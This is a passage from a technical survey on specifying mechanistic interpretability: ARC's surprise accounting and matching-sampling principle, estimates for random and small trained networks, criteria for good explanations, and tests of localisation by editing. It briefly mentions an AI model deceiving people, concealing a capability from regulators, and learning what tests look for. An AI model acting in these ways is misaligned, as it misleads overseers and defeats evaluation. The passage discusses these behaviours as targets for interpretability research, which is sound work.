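A heuristic explanation needs a measure of quality to replace proof length and tightness. ARC proposes to count bits of surprise, where an event of probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The total has two parts:

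$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

The surprise of the explanation itself counts the coincidences it relies on. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves are each a tree of seven gates that takes the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

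Without an explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The explanation then improves in three steps:

1. The final gate is OR. If the choice was between AND and OR, noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to $256\log_2(1/0.75)$, or 106.25 bits.
2. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. At each of the eight inputs, exactly one half has a NOT, and at the seven later connections, the halves always agree. These 15 coincidences cost 15 bits. They make the two halves tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.125 at the final gate, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125.
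3. Wherever the top half has AND, the bottom half has OR, and the reverse. This costs 7 bits for seven pairs of gates. It follows from the rules of logic that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
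| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second step barely lowers the total, but the third step depends on it. A search that kept only patterns with a large immediate benefit could miss the best explanation.

ARC also uses the count to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. The designer of the circuit chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form to make the bottom half, and joined them with an OR. The copying fixed 22 choices in the bottom half and the OR fixed one at the final gate, which accounts for all 23 bits. In general, ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided that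 no other explanation has a lower total.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, but it evaluates explanations of why this particular circuit produces its outputs. The shortest description of those outputs is "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why the circuit produces them.

The bit counts depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of reference class, which is the set of circuits that the actual one supposedly came from. ARC's researchers acknowledge that they have not resolved this problem. Counting the final OR as 1 bit assumes that AND and OR were the only options. If XOR and its negation had been equally likely options, the final gate would count as 2 bits, and so would each of the seven pairs. The total for the same explanation of the same circuit would then be 31 bits instead of 23. The alternatives are much less obvious for a neural network.

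### Coherent estimates and accurate ones

One way to constrain heuristic estimators without choosing a reference class is to require that their estimates fit together. ARC's researchers have proposed several such conditions. Linearity is the simplest:

$$G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi).$$

Another condition is modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. It concerns an estimator that has seen some arguments $\Pi'$ and estimates what it would conclude from a larger set $\Pi$:

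$$G\bigl(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = G(Y \mid \Pi') \qquad \text{whenever } \Pi' \subseteq \Pi.$$

An estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If its current estimate is 30 and it predicts that its estimate will be 40 once it is given one more argument, it should already output 40.

These equations rule out some bad estimators but don't identify a good one. An algorithm that returns 0 for every expression satisfies both. ARC therefore also needed a standard of accuracy, and in 2025 it adopted random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the organisation previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its methods were good enough.

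### Matching random sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. This works badly for rare events. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a flag is $10^{-18}$, so finding one example would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who understands the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about a million samples for each, and multiply the three estimates.

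ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that understanding structure never does worse than sampling. In a first version, a network $M_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and the estimator $G$ receives the weights, an explanation $\pi$ at most about as long as the weights, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It may use about as much computation as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and must satisfy

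$$\bigl(G(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.005, and the estimator has to do at least as well.

As ARC points out, this version has a trivial solution, because the explanation can contain the answer. ARC fixes this by dividing the input into a context $c$ and the rest, $x$. The estimator has to estimate the average over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, and the condition applies to its average error over contexts. The trivial solution then fails because a short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

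Third, the estimator must be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined formally. Loosely, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 20 input bits and a simple heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would correct only the 100 tested cases and return $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001, until someone supplied an explanation that covers the other inputs.

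ARC believes the principle because it holds that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a heuristic argument predicts that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, and the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. If the cause is that different gates reuse the same inputs, the explanation can include that fact. If the cause is that only 10 input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation can identify those bits, and the estimator can check every combination.

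The talk summary *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The principle has the parts of a specification, but its test needs a definition of "mechanistic", because without one ordinary sampling would pass the test.

The error condition is also weak for the rare events that motivate it. If a network's output is 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its variance is about $p$, and a guess of 0 has a squared error of $p^2$, so the guess meets the condition whenever $p$ is below about $\varepsilon^2$. An estimator allowed as much computation as a million samples can therefore guess 0 for any event rarer than about one in a million. ARC expects that an estimator which matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee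 this.

### Results for random networks

The clearest success so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use the weights of a particular multi-layer perceptron to estimate its average output when the inputs follow a normal distribution.

For example, let a single unit compute $y = \max(0,\, 3x_1 + 4x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum $3x_1 + 4x_2$ is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A standard formula then gives the mean of $y$ as $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.995. Estimating this mean by sampling would require about 85,000 inputs for a typical error of 0.01.

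In deeper layers the activations are no longer exactly normal, so Wu and colleagues describe them by their cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means and covariances. The higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from normal. Their algorithm works layer by layer to the output, approximating each layer's cumulants up to a chosen order $K$ from those of the layer before. A larger $K$ takes more computation but gives smaller errors in wide enough networks.

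For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most on the order of $1/n^2$ and the activation function is a polynomial. Their experiments use the more common function $\max(0, z)$. At width 256, the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it began to do worse than sampling when $K$ reached 4.

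They also measured relative error on rare events, which addresses the problem with guessing zero. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the algorithm kept its relative error below 30% for events with probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but minor operations take up most of the running time in the current implementation.

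These networks need no explanation $\pi$, because training has not shaped their weights. The result shows that assuming no structure works well when there is none. Wu and colleagues list trained networks, very deep networks and narrow networks as open problems. When they used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer hold once the weights start to change.

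In 2025, ARC also reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer's weights are trained. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks.

### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how much harder trained networks are. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

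The smallest of the three that ARC describes has 10 weights and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. A version that ARC built by hand shows how the task can work. After the first number, its two hidden units hold $\max(0, x_0)$ and $\max(0, -x_0)$, whose difference is $x_0$. After the second, they hold

$$\max(0,\, x_1 - x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \max(0,\, x_0 - x_1),$$

so whichever unit is active shows which number is smaller. The trained network's weights have the same signs but don't balance as exactly, and it makes an error about once in 13,000 inputs.

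ARC estimated this error rate from the weights with a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of coefficients that agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation that training applied, so it considers this network fully understood.

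| Weights | Numbers read | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Fully understood, according to ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | much more efficient | yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly equal | more or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes | no |

ARC could go through the possible cases for the two smaller networks, using approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for the 32-weight network. The number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length, so this method fails for the 432-weight network.

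ARC instead looked for features in that network. It found that one hidden unit approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none was positive. Another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others store the maximum with one number left out, an idea ARC used to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. These features are a good partial explanation by the usual standards of interpretability, but they have not given ARC an estimate of the original network's accuracy that is competitive with sampling. This is because most of the other 11 hidden units have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the approximation errors grow as the features become more complex. ARC says that producing a competitive estimate would be a major research breakthrough.

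ARC has offered the 432-weight network as an open challenge. Large language models can easily do the same tasks, so ARC considers understanding such networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

### Doubts about finding explanations

The main form of the principle requires only that a good explanation exist. ARC also has a version that requires the explanation to be findable. In that version, an explaining algorithm runs alongside training, has access to everything the training algorithm does, and must produce $\pi$ using about as much computation. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* named finding sufficiently specific explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be tractable.

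Matolcsi became sceptical of ARC's agenda after more than a year as a researcher there. One of his objections, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that nobody knows how to allocate an explanation's limited length well, which he argues is necessary for explaining anything interesting. A network has far more regularities than any explanation can cover, and most of them don't matter for its performance. ARC's plan at the time was to measure an explanation's quality in a way that gives more weight to the things that are more important to explain, but this still requires defining the measure.

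ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections to its research. Someone at ARC has replied that a framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful even if the larger plan failed, as long as people could convincingly apply it to neural networks.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher's own assessment, also raises the problem that a network's weights might hide its structure. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. If weights could hide structure in the same way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to monitor training and record each structure as it forms.

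Real data is another difficulty, since nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. The essay accepts sampling to estimate such frequencies, arguing that the world's data has not been optimised to fool examiners, as a trained network may have been.

According to the essay, ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", where the type is using structure once someone has found it, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

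## Why a complete specification has been hard to give

In ARC's matching sampling principle, the explanation $\pi$ only has to help an algorithm estimate a number, so it doesn't have to be readable by a person. Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can follow, but they have no agreed formal measure of this. They also want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose can fail another.

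### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself and not the larger system around it, such as the procedure that picks words from the network's probabilities.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows a chain of causes from input to output, with no unexplained gaps.
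- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could contradict.

These conditions exclude mere correlations and accounts that rely on what a language model writes about its own reasoning, but they allow a record of every arithmetic step the network performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, accept that this record is a valid explanation but deny that it is a good one. To separate good explanations from merely valid ones, they take a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. They argue that these properties make an explanation more likely to be true. The table gives the main ones for an explanation $E$ of observations $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$.

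| Virtue | What it rewards | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | fitting the observations | $P(x \mid E)$ |
| Precision | narrow, risky predictions | average of $\log P(x \mid E)$ over possible data |
| Co-explanation | accounting for observations together | $\log \dfrac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$ |
| Fruitfulness | predicting later observations $x'$ | $P(x' \mid E)$ |
| Simplicity | few entities, a short description, or a short generating program | three rival measures |
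| Being hard to vary | no small edit improves the balance of fit and complexity | local maximum of $\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$ |
| Lawfulness | appeal to general laws about networks | none |

The formulas alone do not always show which explanation is better. Suppose that, under one explanation, a network's answers to two questions are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. If both are right, the joint probability is 1/2 and the product of the separate probabilities is 1/4, so co-explanation is 1 bit. An exact algorithm that predicts both answers with certainty gets 0 bits, because the joint probability and the product are both 1. If the algorithm gets a single output wrong, its accuracy is 0, however many others it gets right. Comparing two algorithms this way requires first assuming an error rate for each.

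Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the record of every arithmetic step chiefly because it isn't simple, though it does well on accuracy and precision. But they also say that the right measure of simplicity is an open question, and their formula for being hard to vary depends on that measure through the complexity measure $k$.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi motivate their list with a dispute about small networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, and there are 120. Each network takes two permutations as input and must output the one that results from applying both in turn.

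In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network multiplies matrices. One can write each permutation as a $5 \times 5$ matrix, and the product of two such matrices is the matrix of the combined permutation. The network then gives each candidate answer a score, which for these matrices is the number of objects that the candidate and the product send to the same place. Only the right answer scores 5. (The networks actually use smaller matrices, which are building blocks of these.)

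*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) proposed that the network works with sets of permutations, such as all those that send object 2 to place 4. The two inputs to a hidden unit cancel when the combined permutation belongs to that unit's set. Otherwise the unit can activate, which raises the scores of answers outside the set.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition doesn't favor either of these explanations. If it is applied strictly, neither qualifies, because both have gaps. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the hidden units multiply the matrices, and that Stander and colleagues left many of the weights undetermined. Accuracy doesn't favor either explanation, since every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both of the properties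 that the earlier papers had observed in individual units.

Wu and colleagues moved the dispute forward by finding more structure. The matrices permute a small set of vectors, and each unit's weights come from such a set. For the weights that connect one input to one unit, this description is logically equivalent to the two earlier observations combined. It also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another of the same size, because a minimal circuit needs $5^2 = 25$ units for the first and $10^2 = 100$ for the second.

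Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so running it once shows whether it is right on every input. The program then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs on which the ideal network's margin is larger than that difference. For 100 trained networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The proven lower bound on accuracy averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks with a 0% bound do depart from the explanation. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% every time.

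That is good evidence for the new explanation where it works, but the 0% doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from an informal explanation into a bound is itself informal, so a poor bound may come from a poor translation. A ranking by compact proofs therefore depends on the translator's skill and judgement.

### Intelligible to whom

Readers who know group theory will find Wu and colleagues' explanation short and clear, but most other people won't. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has. A specification that requires explanations to be intelligible would therefore have to describe the reader. Experiments could measure intelligibility, for example by testing how well people predict a network's outputs after reading the explanation, but the results would depend on who took part and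 what they had to predict.

Some networks might also use concepts that people cannot learn, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They call the opposite hypothesis the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". They regard the weak form as a precondition for the field's success, but they don't argue that it is true and leave "most" and the complexity class undefined. If the principle is false, a specification that requires a faithful and intelligible explanation may have no solution for some networks.

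### Different purposes need different tests

The right answer depends on the purpose, as in the three-unit network, which outputs $x_1$ through the units $h_1 = x_1$, $h_2 = x_1 \text{ AND } x_2$ and $h_3 = x_1$.

| Purpose | What is enough |
|---|---|
| Predict the output | the rule "the output is $x_1$" |
| Edit the network so that it outputs 1 | fixing any one unit at 1 |
| Guarantee that the output is 0 whenever $x_1$ is 0 | a check of every such input |
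| Understand how the network works | all three units, including the fact that $h_1$ and $h_3$ are duplicates |

The edit works at $h_2$, although deleting $h_2$ never changes the output. The edit's success is enough for someone who only wants to control the network, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally produces its output.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that having several ways to divide up a system is normal in science. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the true level of analysis. The paper recommends judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

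The purpose also determines which behaviour needs explaining, and that behaviour can be hard to define. For example, many researchers hope to find deception inside networks. On the standard philosophical definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something false, but it is controversial whether language models have intentions. One could drop the requirement of intention and count any output that predictably misleads people as deception. Williams and colleagues point out that this removes much of the reason to look inside the network, because the definition would then mention only outputs and their effects.

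They also imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and the third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and tells them to get emergency care. A purely mechanical definition of "concealing information" would cover all three, but developers would want to remove only the first.

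### Edits that work almost anywhere

Researchers often bypass these questions by editing the activations at a candidate location. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, they conclude that the location encodes a concept. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested how strong this evidence is.

Wang and Veitch started from an earlier method, inference-time intervention, applied to the language model Alpaca-7B. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish truthful from false answers, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then adds to each selected head's output a vector pointing from the average activation for false answers towards the average for truthful ones. Wang and Veitch scored the edited model's answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, because a model that always declined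 to answer would never say anything false. Editing the 16 selected heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. By the usual standard, this result showed that truthfulness was located in those heads.

But the added vector might simply be a poor edit for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location, using a method for aligning whole models. For each question $x_i$ with a truthful answer $y_i^+$ and a false one $y_i^-$, training minimises

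$$\sum_i \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2,$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target is to multiply the odds of the truthful answer over the false one by $e^5$, or about 148.

To confine the edit to chosen heads, they replace a layer's output $r$ with

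$$r' = r + (a \cdot o) \sum_h W_h b_h.$$

Here $o$ lists the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream. Training adjusts the vectors $a$ and $b_h$, and $b_h$ must be zero for every head outside the chosen set.

With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as aligning the full model, but 16 random heads often did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them worked as well as full alignment, though none of the five had an accurate probe. If that share held for the whole model, roughly 200 heads would each work as well on their own, but 24 is a small sample.

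Judging from the equation, this is possible because every head writes to the residual stream, so an edit can be made through any head, whatever that head normally does. The restriction to chosen heads also applies only to $b_h$. The strength of the edit, $a \cdot o$, can depend on all the heads in the layer, so even a "single-head" edit can use information from the others. This makes the single-head result less surprising, but it doesn't restore the evidence for the original claim, because the edits at the 16 selected heads could also use information from the whole layer.

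Wang and Veitch consider what "localised" could mean, in a discussion that Adolfi and colleagues cite for the lack of formal problem statements. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is localised if some edit at the location changes it, so any successful edit trivially proves localisation. In the strongest sense, the location must be unique or at least necessary. Someone who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads would need the strong sense. There may be useful meanings in between, but Wang and Veitch see none that a location could satisfy if it were no better than a random one.

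That minimum requirement can be written as a test. Let $V(L)$ be the best score that any permitted edit at location $L$ can achieve:

$$V(L) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{A}(L)} \mathrm{score}(M_e),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(L)$ is the set of permitted edits and $M_e$ is the edited model. A claim of localisation requires $V(L)$ to be clearly higher than $V(L')$ for random locations $L'$ of the same size. The verdict depends on $\mathcal{A}$. With simple added vectors, the selected heads passed, and with trained edits, they failed. Causal abstraction has the same problem with its alignment maps.

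The experiment covers one behaviour in one model. It also doesn't rule out that the selected heads are special in some other way, and they did do slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in a very different setting. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still favoured it.

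### Networks with planted answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary trained network, so researchers also test their methods on networks built to contain a known one, such as the transformers that Tracr compiles. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so for InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to follow a known algorithm. They used interchange interventions, which swap in a component's activations from another input. Training penalises the network if its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's, or if a swap in a component that the algorithm doesn't use changes the output. The second penalty is meant to stop the network from doing the task in some other way.

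A planted answer partly specifies the problem, because it determines which answers count as correct for the network it was planted in. It still leaves choices open, such as the type of ablation, and in Miller and colleagues' Tracr example that choice changed which circuit was correct. InterpBench builds in causal abstraction's standard of correctness, so it can't test whether that standard is right. A network that meets the standard for the planted algorithm might also meet it for other algorithms.

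Success on planted algorithms also cannot show that ordinary networks contain anything similar, because people wrote the planted algorithms and so made them intelligible. Only the Tracr circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models, for which the correct answer is unknown. It ranks circuit-finding methods by how well their circuits, at a range of circuit sizes, preserve the model's behaviour. It ranks methods for locating variables by how well the model's behaviour matches a proposed algorithm under interchange interventions. These scores make results comparable, but they are a substitute for checking against a known answer. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, as expected, because its training objective is nearly the same as the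 score.

### Whether to define the problem first

Wang and Veitch conclude that precise, falsifiable claims and clear standards of evidence would have prevented the failure they found. This is the best practical argument for formalising first. If researchers had defined localisation by comparison with random heads under the best edit, nobody could have mistaken the earlier result for proof. Work on causal abstraction has also shown that one definition can reveal what separately invented methods have in common. ARC goes further and avoids the need to measure intelligibility.

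The usual objection is that a precise definition can still be wrong, as with causal abstraction under unrestricted maps, or can depend on an arbitrary choice, as ARC's surprise accounting depends on its reference class. However, people could prove the theorem that showed the problem with unrestricted maps only because the definition was exact.

Williams and colleagues want philosophers to help clarify the concepts first. For instance, researchers use "feature" to mean both a direction in a network and the input property that the direction represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Separating them gives two questions with different tests: which properties a network represents, and which of its parts represent them.

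Their best evidence is a case in which a philosophical distinction led to an experiment. Early studies of introspection in language models measured only whether the models' reports about themselves were accurate. Philosophers objected that a model could produce accurate reports by inferring them from general knowledge about systems like itself. Later researchers therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, can predict it.

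Williams and colleagues answer the objection that interpretability researchers can do their own philosophy by saying that doing it well takes training, and that people without it risk reinventing old ideas. A harder objection is that researchers who accept many valid explanations can use this to excuse a bad method. Williams and colleagues suggest that feature splitting looks like a failure only to someone who assumes there is one true list of features. That is a fair point about splitting, which varies with a dictionary size that the researcher chooses, but it doesn't excuse the instability that Paulo and Belrose found when they changed only the random seed.

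### Usefulness or full understanding

Others prefer to judge interpretability by what it can do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well, and tracks progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

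The main argument for this approach is that time is short. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises him as seeing no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman ones. Simple methods also already work on current models. In the interview, Nanda calls probes "really simple, really boring" but effective, and recommends a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

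In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He argues that the field is making progress towards simpler and rigorously faithful circuits, and cites his team's work on weight-sparse transformers. His first argument for understanding is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to diagnose what is going on. This matters most when behaviour reveals little. If two models do equally well on every proxy task, one because it is honest and the other because it has learned what the tests look for, a researcher could tell them apart only by examining their internals.

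Pragmatists reply that a goal can be valuable without being achievable. Researchers train weight-sparse transformers to be easier to interpret, so good circuits in them don't yet show that anyone can fully explain the models that companies deploy.

The pragmatic approach still uses specifications. A proxy task states what is given, what to return and which answers count as correct, so it completely specifies a narrower problem. But the claim that success on the proxy carries over to the real goal is informal. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post, yogesh attacks this claim and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Wang and Veitch's experiment shows how the claim can fail. A team whose proxy was the truthfulness of a model's answers could rightly count an edit at a random head as a success, but it would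 have no grounds for using that head as a lie detector.
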